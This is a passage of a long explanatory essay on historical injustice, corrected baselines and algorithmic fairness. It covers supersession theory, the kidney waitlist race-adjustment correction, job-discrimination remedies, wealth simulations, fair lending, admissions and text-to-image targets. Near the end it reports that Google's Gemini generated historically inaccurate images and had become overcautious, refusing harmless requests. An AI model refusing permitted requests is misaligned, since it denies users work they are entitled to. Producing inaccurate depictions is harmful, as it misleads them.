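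Meyer and Waligore also distinguish dormant from final supersession. A dormant claim revives when circumstances allow, so the Fs would have to leave if a new waterhole appeared. Supersession might be final if people had lived at the waterhole for so many generations that expelling them would be wrong even if a new one appeared. Waldron has since agreed that supersession is a matter of degree, but he resists the idea that the original owners must always get better terms.

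### What the Fs still owe

In *Supersession, Reparations, and Restitution*, Harrison (2021) argues that changed circumstances can override restitution but not reparation. Restitution means returning the very thing someone took. Reparation means making up for the injury a wrong caused, which the wrongdoer can do with money, practical help or an apology.

Suppose the Fs took their 600 litres a day for five years before the drought. They can't give back the waterhole without dying, but they have used 1,095,000 litres of the Gs' water. If the Fs now share equally and also return the 80 litres a day they can spare, they will take 37.5 years to return it all. In the meantime the Fs live on 400 litres a day and the Gs have 800, as in the example of partial supersession, but this arrangement ends when the Fs have returned what they took.

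Harrison suggests that the New Zealand government could help Māori groups buy land within their original holdings as it comes up for sale. An apology is still possible even where nobody has anything to spare.

He accuses Waldron of confusing the two kinds of redress. That seems a fair complaint about the 1992 article, but by 2004 Waldron was already distinguishing whether the Fs' use is still unjust from whether they owe compensation for the invasion. Waldron has since said explicitly that supersession doesn't cancel compensation for the original wrong. He and Waldron now agree on most of this.

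Reparation is also less secure than Harrison suggests, because he makes it depend on injury. He imagines a later time when every group's resources have shrunk to a bare minimum. People born into the wronged group after that would have been poor with or without the theft, so he says they have no claim to reparation. Changed circumstances have ended their claim too, even if we don't call this supersession.

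Lambrecht (2025), in *Supersession-Proof Reparations*, tries to avoid this by basing claims on wrongful action instead of wrongful injury. On the injury model, a person has a claim only if the wrong left her worse off, which brings back the non-identity problem. She must also trace her present disadvantage to a particular wrong generations ago, even though many later events could have produced the same disadvantage. On the action model, she only needs to have been a victim of the wrong. If a stranger sleeps in your bed while you are away and you never find out, he has wronged you without making you worse off.

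For this to help descendants, a past act must be able to wrong people who were not yet born. Lambrecht illustrates this with Rahul Kumar's argument that American slavery assigned inferior status to Black people as a type, and so also wronged later members of that type. This is plausible for laws that declare a whole group inferior, but less so for the farm worker's stolen wages, because the landowner may have had no attitude toward the worker's great-grandchildren.

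Lambrecht says that neither model determines how much anyone should receive. When he discusses compensation, he describes it as establishing "the situation that ought to have occurred". So his model can explain why someone has a claim without comparing her life with an alternative one, but anyone setting an amount still needs a baseline.

### Wrongs that continue

Sanderson, a member of the Opaskwayak Cree Nation, thinks Waldron goes wrong partly by treating the injustice as historic. In *Redressing the Right Wrong* (2024), he argues that the greatest wrong against Indigenous peoples is the suppression of institutions that affirm their values, cultures and identities, and that it is still going on. Redress would mean returning such institutions, in modern form, to Indigenous communities. Murdock also objects to treating settler colonial injustice as confined to the past.

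Waldron could reply that the Fs' use of the waterhole also continued but stopped being unjust. This comparison doesn't fit Sanderson's main example well, though. A larger population needs more water and farmland, but it's hard to see why anyone would go without food because a First Nation ran its own schools. Waldron also argues that people now expect a state to do much more than governments did in the 1840s, so old forms of sovereignty may no longer be adequate. That argument would be stronger if Indigenous peoples had had an equal part in forming those expectations.

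Waldron writes that everything depends on which circumstances are morally significant. Christie, in *The supersession of Indigenous understandings of justice and morals*, asks where Indigenous understandings fit into that judgement. Writers on supersession usually start from ideas such as John Locke's view that people acquire land by working on it. Christie describes Indigenous societies as starting from webs of mutual responsibility that include the natural world. Someone who thinks of land this way might not accept that the arrival of more settlers weakens a people's connection with it.

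Canadian law shows that a baseline can depend heavily on whose understanding of past entitlements it uses. For over a century, Canadian courts refused to recognise that Indigenous communities had substantive property rights in their lands. As Christie recounts, the Supreme Court held in 1997 that such rights had existed since the Crown asserted sovereignty. A model of past entitlements built from earlier court decisions would have omitted these rights.

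### A reward for delay

The most common objection to the thesis is that it encourages people to keep what they have taken until circumstances change in their favour. Waldron answers that the thesis never gives anyone a reason to leave an injustice in place. The Fs should go home on the first day, and others should make them go if they can. Stopping the Fs is more urgent because the Gs' claim may one day lapse.

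He also considers whether we should refuse to apply the thesis to deter future thieves. He compares this to hanging an innocent man to prevent worse crimes. If justice now requires the Gs to share, turning the Fs away as a warning to others would be a new injustice.

This is convincing about the Fs' children, who are innocent, but much less so about a government or company that took the land itself and then stalled in court for decades. The better answer is probably that the debt keeps growing. If the Fs owe 600 litres for every day they stayed before the drought, waiting gains them little, as long as someone eventually enforces the debt.

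### Fixed and moving targets

The stranded Fs show why a designer cannot compute the corrected distribution once and have a system aim for it. A distribution based on New Zealand in 1840 would also leave out most of the people who live there now.

Regularly recalculating the target from present needs would shrink a valid claim each year it went unmet, because the people who hold the land would come to depend on it more and the people who lost it would build more of their lives elsewhere. Records of present need alone do not show whether a need was caused by a drought or by a refusal to honor the claim.

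A designer could guard against this by keeping two records. One would list who may use the water now and would change with needs and population. The other would list what each group owes for the past and would shrink only when someone repaid a debt or there was another good reason to cancel it. The usual training set has a single label for each case, so it doesn't separate current entitlements from past debts. If the label for the Fs is 400 litres, they could be entitled to 480 and repaying 80, or entitled to only 400. The difference matters after 37.5 years, when Fs who are entitled to 480 litres should go back to receiving the full amount.

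### Building a just world instead

In *Reconsidering Reparations*, the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò defends a position that takes history into account without restoring the old baseline. In an interview with the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, he describes a "constructive view" that reparations for slavery and colonialism should build a just world, and that the places that inherited the liabilities of the past should pay the most for it. He contrasts this with repairing harm and with repairing relationships, for example through apologies or truth commissions.

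When asked about money in Dissent's *How to Repair the Planet*, he says he wants "checks and sea walls and community control". LPE Project's *Reconsidering Reparations* explains that the sea walls are needed because climate change threatens to add to the inequalities left by slavery and colonialism. On the dry plain, his approach might mean digging a new well and charging the Fs most of the cost. This would not require working out how much water each G would have drunk without the invasion.

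Táíwò's view can accommodate changed circumstances, because they only change what needs to be built. Unpaid claims also remain, since past wrongs still affect who pays. But like Nozick's shortcut of favouring the worst-off group, Táíwò's approach may give little to victims' descendants who have done well.

Dividing the cost may still require a baseline. A review of Táíwò's *Reconsidering Reparations* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews discusses a court case in which a man had to pay for the damage his boat did to a dock, although he was not at fault. The reviewer points out that this kind of liability generally depends on who caused the harm, whereas Táíwò makes it depend on how far people have benefited or suffered. Measuring a benefit requires an estimate of what the person would otherwise have had. Rough estimates may be good enough for dividing the cost of a sea wall between countries,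 but a system could not use them to work out what a particular family should pay.

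## Where have corrected baselines been calculated and used?

American hospitals have calculated individual corrections for more than 21,000 kidney patients by determining when each would have become eligible for a transplant under a fairer formula. Since the 1970s, courts have made similar estimates for victims of job discrimination. Economists have simulated how wealth would have developed after slavery under equal conditions. These estimates become less certain as the wrong becomes more distant, though other factors also contribute to the uncertainty.

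### Giving back time on the kidney list

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from the amount of creatinine, a waste product, in a patient's blood. A lower estimated glomerular filtration rate (eGFR) means worse kidney function. In the United States, an adult on the transplant list begins accumulating waiting time when her eGFR is 20 or less, or when she starts dialysis. People who have waited longer generally get a kidney sooner.

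A formula published in 1999 raised estimated kidney function by 21% for every Black patient, and a later one raised it by 16%. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh et al., 2026) traces these adjustments to an unsupported belief that Black people have more muscle. Because of the adjustments, a Black patient's kidneys had to be worse than a White patient's before the patient could start waiting for a transplant.

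The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which sets national transplant rules, banned race-based formulas for estimating kidney function (eGFR) in July 2022. From January 2023, it also required hospitals to correct the waiting times of patients affected by those formulas. Under OPTN's *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate* (2022), a patient qualifies if the system lists her as Black or African-American and documents show that her eGFR was above 20 but would have been 20 or less under a race-neutral calculation.

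Poff (2022) works through some examples in a briefing paper. In one, a patient's eGFR is 22 with the race adjustment and 19 without it, which fits the 16% formula (22 ÷ 1.159 ≈ 19). If her blood test was on 1 December 2020 and she joined the list on 1 June 2022, her waiting time now starts on the earlier date and she gains 18 months. A patient whose eGFR is 14 with the adjustment and 11 without it gains no waiting time, because both results are below the cutoff of 20.

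Poff's claim that patients get the "exact amount of waiting time they would have received" under a race-neutral formula is too strong, because the correction assumes that a Black patient would have registered the day she qualified. Waiting time based on eGFR can't normally begin before registration, so a White patient who had an eGFR of 19 in December 2020 but joined the list in June 2022 would start waiting in June 2022. The assumption is a generous guess about what the Black patient and her doctors would have done, but it has some basis, because a falsely good result can delay a referral.

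The rule also accepts any race-neutral formula, so it allows more than one baseline "without the race adjustment", and these can give different results. For a 50-year-old Black man with 3.4 milligrams of creatinine per decilitre of blood, the older 16% formula gives 23 with the adjustment and 20 without it, so he qualifies. A 2021 formula, which researchers fitted without using race, gives 21, so he would have to wait until his kidneys got slightly worse. The OPTN's committees considered requiring the 2021 formula but decided against it.

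### Who got time back

*1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report* (Howell, 2024) found that 13,528 patients had their waiting time changed in the first year, with a median gain of 1.7 years and a maximum of 21. By June 2025, 21,119 patients had gained a total of 51,061 years of waiting time.

The committees had also considered giving every affected patient the same credit, but rejected this because the delays varied so much. A flat credit would have had the advantage of not requiring old blood tests. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues found that only 109 of the 274 patients flagged for review got time back. Another 104 lacked the necessary laboratory results, and the remaining 61 had died, left the list or already received a transplant.

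*An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports that fewer than one in three Black candidates nationally got a credit. Some had no earlier tests because doctors first found their disease when their kidneys failed. The correction accounts for the formula but not for whatever kept these patients from seeing a doctor earlier.

It may also favour people who had better care, since they probably had more old results to find, as the transplant researcher Jesse Schold suggests in *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting List* (Glasgow, 2026). At Northwestern, the patients who got time back did not differ significantly from the rest in insurance, education or neighbourhood deprivation, but data from a single hospital could easily fail to show a modest difference. In June 2025, an OPTN committee proposed that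 every hospital write down which sources it will search (Poff, 2025, *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*).

### Did more Black patients get kidneys?

HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) summarizes a study by Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues, which compared transplant rates before and after the policy among 181,314 candidates. When the policy began, the rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings (95% confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). It then fell by 0.10 a month, but the rate for everyone else fell equally fast, so the decline doesn't show that the benefit wore off. By June 2025, 7,484 of the patients with credits had received a kidney, though some would have received one anyway.

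An earlier analysis, *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications* (Lyden, Miller and colleagues, 2024), also found a rise for Black candidates but not for similar candidates of other races. Deaths on the waiting list were declining, with no apparent difference between the groups.

Donated kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the list moves others down. Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change for other candidates, with an interval from a fall of 1.8 transplants per 1,000 listings to a rise of 0.7. Black candidates made up 31% of the total, so if all their extra kidneys had come from other candidates, the rate for those candidates would have fallen by roughly 2.4. That is outside the interval, so the study is evidence against a complete transfer but not against a partial one.

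The credit moves a patient up the list but doesn't compensate her for extra years on dialysis. In February 2026, a federal judge in Los Angeles was considering whether patients could bring a class action over the old formula, according to Daily Journal's *Judge weighs class status in race-based kidney scoring suit* (2026).

### Back pay and the next vacancy

Employers rarely hire by comparing one number with a threshold, so courts have to estimate more of what would have happened without discrimination. Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 bans employment discrimination. In *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), Black workers at a North Carolina paper mill challenged a seniority system that had kept them in the worse jobs, and the trial court refused them back pay partly because the company had not acted in bad faith. The Supreme Court held that good faith was not enough reason to refuse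 back pay, which is meant to make victims whole by putting them as nearly as possible where they would have been without the discrimination. Courts may refuse it only for reasons that would not defeat the purposes of the Act if every court applied them.

Suppose a company unlawfully refuses a worker a job that pays $50,000 a year, and he finds another that pays $38,000. His back pay is $12,000 a year, because the Act subtracts what a victim earned in the meantime or could have earned with reasonable diligence. He would get no more if he had stopped looking for work. This largely resolves the earlier worry about the farm worker who takes a second job after his wages are stolen, while another man gives up. The Act also limits how far back the calculation can go, to two years before the victim files a charge with the federal agency.

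*Teamsters v. United States* (1977) concerned a trucking company that in 1971 had 1,828 long-distance drivers, of whom 8 were Black and 5 had Spanish surnames. Under "rightful place" relief, a victim of hiring discrimination waits for the next vacancy and then receives the seniority he would have had if the company had hired him fairly. This restores his place in the order for promotions and layoffs, which money doesn't do. No current driver loses his job to make room for him, but in a later layoff he may keep his job while a driver who was hired before him loses his.

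The Court dealt with uncertainty about who would have been hired mainly by deciding who has to prove what. Once the government shows that a company regularly discriminated, courts presume that discrimination was the reason it rejected each minority applicant. The company can rebut this by showing, for example, that an applicant was unqualified or that there was no vacancy. People who never applied can also get relief, since a "Whites Only" sign harms those who see it and walk away. But they must prove that they would have applied, and Waldron thinks nobody can reconstruct choices of this kind that were never made. The Court accepted that recreating the past would be somewhat imprecise.

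Sometimes there were fewer jobs than victims. If 10 equally qualified applicants lost a fair chance at 4 jobs, and each job was worth $20,000 in lost pay, a court can divide the $80,000 equally and give each applicant $8,000. A federal appeals court required this kind of division in *Dougherty v. Barry* (1989), where eight firefighters had competed for two promotions. This is a fair way to share the money, but as with the expected value of the stolen wages, nobody would have ended up with $8,000 if the hiring had been fair.

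The law also sets the date from which the correction starts. In *Teamsters*, the Court ruled out retroactive seniority from before July 1965, when Title VII took effect. A driver whom the company turned away in 1963 because he was Black was wronged just as much as one it turned away in 1966, but the legal baseline does not correct the earlier driver's loss.

### Wealth since Emancipation

*Wealth of Two Nations* (Derenoncourt, Kim and colleagues, 2024) estimates wealth per person for Black and White Americans from 1860 to 2020. These estimates bear on how much wealth Black Americans would have today if they had faced equal conditions since slavery ended, a question no court has to decide. According to NBER's *Exploring 160 Years of the Black-White Wealth Gap*, the average White American had almost 60 times as much wealth as the average Black American in 1860, when 90% of Black Americans lived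 in slavery. The ratio had fallen below 30 to 1 by 1870 and is now 6 to 1.

Derenoncourt and colleagues fed these data into a simple model of how each group builds wealth, then simulated what would have happened if conditions had been equal since Emancipation. They found that equal wealth would still be far off, because the two groups started so far apart. The actual gap closed even more slowly than in this simulation and stopped closing after 1950. Since the 1980s it has widened again, as rising asset prices have mostly benefited White households.

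A simple version of the arithmetic shows why equal conditions take so long to work:

Next year's wealth = this year's wealth × (1 + capital gains) + savings rate × income

The following numbers are invented. In 1870, White Americans have wealth worth five years' income and Black Americans have wealth worth a fifth of a year's income, a ratio of 25 to 1. From then on, both groups have the same income, which grows by 2% a year. Both save 5% of it, and their assets rise in value by 1% a year.

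| Change to the assumptions | White-to-Black wealth ratio in 2020 |
|---|---|
| None | 1.3 to 1 |
| Starting ratio of 60 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| Assets rise by 3% a year | 2.2 to 1 |
| Black incomes are half of White incomes throughout | 2.5 to 1 |
| Both of the last two changes | 4.2 to 1 |

Even with no changes, the ratio doesn't fall to 1.1 until about 2109. An error in Black wealth in 1870 hardly matters, because the group starts with almost nothing either way. Asset prices matter much more. If they rise by 3% a year while incomes grow by 2%, the ratio settles near 1.9, even though both groups have the same income and save at the same rate.

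The answer also depends on what "equal conditions" means. In this example, equalising savings rates and capital gains but not incomes gives a ratio of 2.5, and equalising incomes too lowers it to 1.3. Either way, the calculation starts after slavery and keeps the gap that slavery left, so it estimates the effect of later inequality rather than describing a world without slavery.

### Which conditions matter most

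| | Kidney waiting time | Job discrimination | Wealth since Emancipation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the wrong identified? | Yes, a race adjustment in a formula | Yes, once someone proves it in court | Only broadly, as unequal conditions |
| Is the rule mechanical? | Yes, apart from the choice of formula and the date of registration | For pay and seniority, but not for hiring | Yes, but the modeller chooses the rates |
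| Are the people the same? | Yes | Yes | No, the model compares groups |
| Are the records complete? | No, many old blood tests are missing | Often for pay, rarely for people who never applied | No, they combine censuses, state tax records and surveys |
| Is the interval short? | Usually, with a median of 1.7 years | Usually, partly because the law limits it | No, about 150 years |

For calculating a corrected baseline, having a mechanical decision rule seems to matter more than how recently the decision was made. The patient who got 21 years back needed the same calculation as one who got a month, provided that someone had kept her blood test. It may be much harder to work out where a job applicant rejected last week would be now, because the manager compared several people and didn't record how.

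The kidney correction's narrow scope also helps. It changes one date and leaves out anything that might have followed from an earlier transplant, such as better health or a return to work. Including those effects would require the same kind of guesses as the wealth simulation, even for the same patients over the same few years.

A lender could meet most of these conditions if it found a mistake in its own scoring rule. Suppose it discovers that since 2024 its formula has wrongly taken 30 points from applicants in certain neighbourhoods. It can add the points back to every file it kept and see which refused applicants would have passed its cutoff. But it never gave those applicants loans, so it wouldn't know which of them would have repaid and would have no repayment records from them for training a new model.

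## Should a system act here as it would in the corrected world?

Suppose a lender could rerun history without redlining. It would learn that the Black borrower in the toy example would have had a score of 680, and that 85% of people in that position would repay. It would also know that only 60% of people in her actual position repay. (Both percentages are invented.) Even with no doubt about what would have happened, the lender would still have to decide whether to give her the loan.

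### When part of the ideal is missing

The theory of the second best, which the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published in 1956, is about decisions like this. The best state of affairs usually depends on several conditions being met at once. If one can't be met, meeting the others may not help and can make things worse. For example, monopolies and untaxed pollution are both departures from the economist's ideal. If a government breaks up a polluting monopoly but doesn't tax the pollution, the new competitors will produce more, and the extra damage may outweigh the benefit of lower prices.

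In the corrected world, the borrower has $3,000 in savings because her parents owned a house. She borrows money for a delivery van and repays $400 a month. When she falls ill and can't work for four months, she pays the $1,600 she owes for those months from her savings. In the actual world she has $500. If the lender approves the same loan and she falls ill in the same month, she makes one payment and misses the next three. The lender takes the van, and the default on her record makes it harder to rent a flat.

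Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, assume that repaying a loan raises a credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150. With these figures and the repayment rates above, the borrower's score would change on average as follows.

| | With the savings | Without the savings |
|---|---|---|
| Loan approved | +41 | −15 |
| Loan refused | 0 | 0 |

In the corrected world, the applicant has both the savings and the loan. If the lender gives her only the loan in the actual world, she ends up worse off on average than if it had refused her.

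The lender could still lend to her if it offered a payment holiday during illness, or if a charity guaranteed four months of payments. Either would protect her as the savings would have. Even without savings, her score would rise on average if her chance of repaying were above two-thirds. The lender therefore needs to know how the loan will affect her in the actual world.

### Fair lending rules and later credit scores

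The 2018 study was an early demonstration that a rule meant to help a group can lower its members' credit scores. Liu and colleagues model a single round of lending and calculate the average change in a group's score as

Σ π(x) τ(x) Δ(x)

where π(x) is the share of the group with score x, τ(x) is the chance that the lender approves someone with that score, and Δ(x) is the expected change in score for a person who gets a loan.

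"Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning" compares a lender that only maximises profit with one that must approve the same share of each group, and with one that must approve the same share of those in each group who would repay. Lenders usually lose more from a default than they earn from a repaid loan. If a default costs four times the profit on a repaid loan, the lender needs an 80% chance of repayment to break even. If a default also lowers a borrower's credit score by twice as much as repayment raises it, the borrower's score is expected to rise whenever the chance of repayment is above 67%. A lender that maximises profit then lends only to people whose scores are expected to rise, so it doesn't lower either group's average score. Either fairness rule can raise the disadvantaged group's average, leave it unchanged or lower it.

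Liu and colleagues ran simulations using 301,536 American credit scores from 2003. Equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers when a default cost four times the profit from a repaid loan, but not when it cost ten times the profit, presumably because such a cautious lender approves fewer people in both groups. Equal approval rates among people who would repay did not lower the average in either case. If the disadvantaged group is small, a common approval rate for both groups will be close to the one the lender would choose for everyone else, which may be far too high for the smaller group.

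When Leininger and colleagues corrected their mortgage data, the gap in predicted approvals almost disappeared. A lender that followed those predictions would approve the two groups at nearly equal rates, and would run the same risk as in the cases above, which did not involve models trained on a corrected world.

The simulation is limited because it assumes that refusing people loans does them no harm, and it measures their welfare only by their credit scores. Liu and colleagues also show that equal approval rates are more likely to help if the lender underestimates the disadvantaged group. That is a reasonable defence of equal approval rates where it applies, but the scores Bakker and colleagues studied did not underestimate Black borrowers.

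Liu and colleagues suggest that the lender instead decide how much profit to give up, then choose the loans that raise the disadvantaged group's scores the most. This requires a good forecast of how loans affect people, but no estimate of a world without injustice.

A recent study is more encouraging about fairness rules. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) examine when a fairer policy is also at least as good for the lender once borrowers return for another loan. Approving an applicant just below the break-even point costs the lender almost nothing. If she repays, she returns as a better customer, and the later gain can exceed the initial cost.

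They prove this for a fairness measure that depends only on the worse-off group, so improving it never requires approving fewer people from the other group. The main condition is that a disadvantaged applicant at the break-even point will, on average, cost the lender less afterwards if she is approved than if she is refused. Giving fairness little or no weight is then a mistake even by the lender's own standards, because some larger weight does at least as well on both losses and fairness, and better on one of them. If the aim is instead to equalise the groups, the gain from disadvantaged borrowers must also outweigh any loss from refusing more of the advantaged ones.

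A lender's results can improve because a borrower's position got worse. If the lender counts mistaken refusals as well as mistaken approvals among its errors, a borrower who has defaulted becomes easier to classify correctly, because she is now less likely to repay. Valdrighi and colleagues therefore check separately whether borrowers' scores rise. With the 2018 figures, approving people with a 67% to 80% chance of repaying would raise their scores on average, even though a profit-maximising lender would refuse them. The borrower with a 60% chance is below that range.

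### Admission by lottery

Unlike equal approval rates, causal criteria take account of how a disadvantage arose. *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (Nilforoshan, Gaebler and colleagues, 2022) gave an early and rather surprising reason to doubt that this makes them safer.

Nilforoshan and colleagues simulated 100,000 college applicants from two racial groups. One group had fewer educational opportunities, which lowered its members' preparation and test scores on average. The college sees only race and test scores, has a limited number of places, and wants to admit people who will graduate. It may also value admitting people from the disadvantaged group. For each causal criterion they considered, the researchers found the best policy that satisfied it. In every case, another policy produced both more graduates and more students from the disadvantaged group.

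Counterfactual fairness did especially badly, because it provably required giving every applicant the same chance of admission regardless of test scores.

1. Take the applicant with the highest chance of admission.
2. Counterfactual fairness requires her chance to equal the average chance of the people she might have been in the other group.
3. Nobody's chance is higher than hers, so the average can equal hers only if all those people have the same chance as she does.
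4. If she might have had any test score in the other group, everyone in that group must have this chance.
5. Every remaining applicant might also have been any of those people, so the remaining applicants must have the same chance too.

The entrance test described earlier avoids this result because belonging to the disadvantaged group lowers every score by exactly 8 points. The school can admit people from that group who score at least 62 and everyone else who scores at least 70. If the correlation between a person's two possible scores is 0.5 instead of 1, step 4 applies and the school can only use a lottery. Adding applicants' ages to the file would hardly help. As long as race doesn't affect age, the school could then select by age, but still not by test score.

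Path-specific fairness, which blocks only some causal routes from race to the decision, also produced a lottery in this example. Versions that compare broader groups of applicants can avoid the lottery, but the resulting policies are usually still inefficient. Nilforoshan and colleagues prove that, for most of these criteria and almost every possible population, policies that meet the criterion are worse than some alternative for every decision-maker in a broad class. One weaker criterion requires only that the same share of each group's rejected applicants would have graduated if admitted. An efficient policy can sometimes meet it, but not in common cases where the disadvantaged group has a lower average graduation rate.

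The decision-makers in this class differ only in how much they value diversity. The class excludes anyone who believes that applicants have a right to the same treatment in both worlds, and such a person might tolerate having fewer graduates to respect that right. Someone who adopted the criterion to help the disadvantaged group would have more trouble defending it against this result.

The better policies may be illegal, however, because they use a different cutoff for each group. In 2023, the US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard*. Wang (2025) points out in *Identities are not Interchangeable* that American courts apply strict scrutiny to an algorithm's use of race but a less demanding test to its use of gender.

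### Measuring distance from an ideal

These results fit a broader criticism in Fazelpour and Lipton's (2020) *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*. They argue that most work on algorithmic fairness follows a method that political philosophers call ideal theory. Researchers describe a fair world, measure how far the actual world is from it, and adjust the algorithm to reduce the distance.

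One problem with this method is that it treats equally large departures from equal representation alike, even though they can have different causes. At American universities, the ratio of East Asian to White students and the ratio of Black to White students may both differ from what equal representation would require. The first difference arose despite historical discrimination against East Asian people, while the second arose because of discrimination against Black people.

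Reducing the distance can also hurt people the rule is supposed to help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a test on real applications to a computer science graduate programme. The algorithm had to admit men and women at equal rates without using their gender, so it favoured applicants whose files resembled those of typical women. This helped applicants in human-computer interaction, which already attracted more women, and penalised women who applied to study machine learning.

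The distance between the actual and corrected worlds doesn't determine who should act. Redlining may have lowered the borrower's score by 30 points, but the lender, the city and the federal government could each argue that one of the others should make up the difference.

A corrected world avoids part of this criticism because the modeller starts from a particular injustice and traces its effects, so the model represents why two groups differ. But the model doesn't predict what effects a decision will have now. Fazelpour and Lipton would treat an ideal as a hypothesis about what might solve a problem, and revise it if the results are bad.

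A just society might well have race-blind university admissions, and some people conclude that universities should already ignore race. California voters banned race-based affirmative action at the state's public universities in 1996. Keswani and Celis report in *Algorithmic Fairness From the Perspective of Legal Anti-discrimination Principles* that a 2023 analysis by Bleemer suggests students from underrepresented minorities completed fewer degrees and earned less after the ban. If that is right, adopting a rule that might suit a just society left these students worse off.

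The obvious defence of corrected targets is that they are meant to depart from actual outcomes. Keswani and Celis contrast two principles in American discrimination law: anti-classification, which requires decision-makers to ignore protected attributes, and anti-subordination, which requires them to avoid keeping any group in an inferior position, even if that means taking race or sex into account. Under anti-subordination, a model that reproduced every effect of redlining would be perfectly accurate but still unacceptable, so a poorer fit to the old records is not an objection to a corrected model.

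I find this a convincing reply to complaints about accuracy. But anti-subordination is a standard for the effects of policies, so it also counts against a loan that will probably leave the borrower worse off. A lender can depart from past outcomes when deciding whom to help, but it still needs an accurate forecast of whether the loan will help them.

### Whom should a picture show?

Generative models raise a different problem, because a user who asks for a picture of a surgeon isn't applying for anything. The model has to depict someone, so over many requests its pictures will contain some proportion of women and of each racial group.

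The survey *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models* (Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues, 2026) finds that researchers use two main targets for these proportions: equal shares, such as half men and half women, and the actual distribution, taken from a census or workforce statistics. Models often match neither. In one audit, the proportions for only 8 of 43 occupations were within five percentage points of American workforce figures.

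Neither workforce shares nor equal shares represent the corrected world. Suppose that 30% of a country's surgeons are women. Women would appear in 30 of every 100 pictures of surgeons under workforce shares and 50 under equal shares. Without past discrimination, the number might be 45 or 60, depending on what women would have chosen. With race, equal shares can exceed a group's share in the corrected world. If there are five racial groups and one makes up 13% of the population, equal shares would put its members in 20% of the pictures. If they became surgeons as often as everyone else, they would make up 13% of surgeons.

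Smith and colleagues cite user studies in which pictures changed people's beliefs about how groups are distributed in the real world. People can use this evidence to argue either that showing equal shares of men and women hides how few women become surgeons, or that matching their shares of the workforce makes the imbalance seem natural.

People who disagree about whether a system should reflect the present world or the corrected one can still agree that some models are wrong. One study in the survey found that women made up about 25% of the engineers in a model's training data but only 10% of those in the pictures it generated. The model exaggerated the imbalance, so either target would call for more women. Smith and colleagues also complain that most audits name a target without saying how close to it a model must be to pass.

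One common way to change the proportions is to add descriptions such as "female" or "Latino" to prompts that mention only an occupation. This is easy and doesn't require retraining the model, but it can produce badly wrong results if the system ignores the rest of the prompt.

In February 2024, users of Google's Gemini posted images it had generated of German soldiers from 1943, some of them Black or Asian. It had produced similar images of America's founding fathers. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people. The company explained that it had tuned the system to show a range of people but had failed to account for requests where a range was clearly wrong. It said the system had also become too cautious and refused some harmless requests. Google began restoring the feature for paying users that August.

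The pictures of Nazi soldiers don't show a corrected world either, because without Nazi racism there would have been no such army to draw. Someone who wants a picture of an injustice needs the picture to show it, but these pictures kept the army and removed a visible sign of its racism. They also put members of groups the Nazis persecuted among the persecutors.

The episode also influenced American policy. In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which cites a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures. The order requires federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful about factual matters and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build in partisan or ideological judgments unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. The White House budget office issued guidance in December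 2025 that gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

The demand for truthfulness is easy to apply to the soldiers of 1943. It helps less when a user asks for a picture of a surgeon without specifying gender, because a picture of a woman is as accurate as a picture of a man. Over thousands of pictures, matching the shares of men and women in the workforce is also a choice about what to show, so it isn't obviously neutral. The exception for visible judgments seems to allow a corrected target if the developer discloses it.

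### Describing, predicting, allocating and depicting

Whether a corrected target makes sense depends on what someone wants the system to do.

| Task | Example | Where a corrected target fits |
|---|---|---|
| Describing | What share of surgeons are women? | Only when the user asks what the share would have been |
| Predicting | Will this borrower repay? | Not in a forecast of what will actually happen |
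| Allocating | Who should get the loan or the kidney? | As a reason to help someone, together with a forecast of what the help will do |
| Depicting | Draw a surgeon | In imagined or generic scenes, if the user can see and change the choice |

Allocation is the hardest of these, and the second-best problem helps explain why a correction can work well in one case and badly in another. A kidney patient who gets back 18 months of waiting time can benefit from a transplant much as she would have in a world without the race adjustment. But the borrower's loan depends on savings that the correction doesn't give her.

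Chatbots do all four tasks, sometimes in one conversation, so a correction meant for one can make another worse. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) uses 16,000 multiple-choice questions to test whether language models recognise when groups should be treated differently. The right answer treats both groups the same in half of the questions and singles out one group in the other half. For example, a synagogue hiring a director may prefer Reform Jews to Presbyterians, and a clothing shop that bans headgear may turn away an applicant for wearing a baseball cap but not for wearing a hijab.

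They used two scores. The first is the share of questions in the first half that a model answers correctly. The second also falls when the model wrongly singles out a group in the other half. A model that answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly in the first half and wrongly singles out a group in 300 of 1,000 in the second gets 0.70 on both scores, with the second calculated as 700 ÷ (700 + 300). If it wrongly singles out a group 700 times, its second score falls to 0.50.

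Wang and colleagues tested ten models in late 2024. The two that did best on existing fairness tests scored at least 0.95 on them but seldom above 0.75 on the new tests. This gap is less surprising given that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of the 37 earlier tests they reviewed by always treating groups the same. More capable models were better on the second measure but not on the first. These models are now old, so their scores may not describe current systems.

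Adding instructions to be unbiased lowered the first score in nearly every case, which is the most relevant result for corrected targets. For instance, a model would correctly answer that women were overrepresented in some occupation, and then, when told to be fair, answer that neither sex was. The instruction might be sensible for hiring decisions, but it made the model wrong about the workforce. Instructions to notice differences led the models to single out groups even when they shouldn't.

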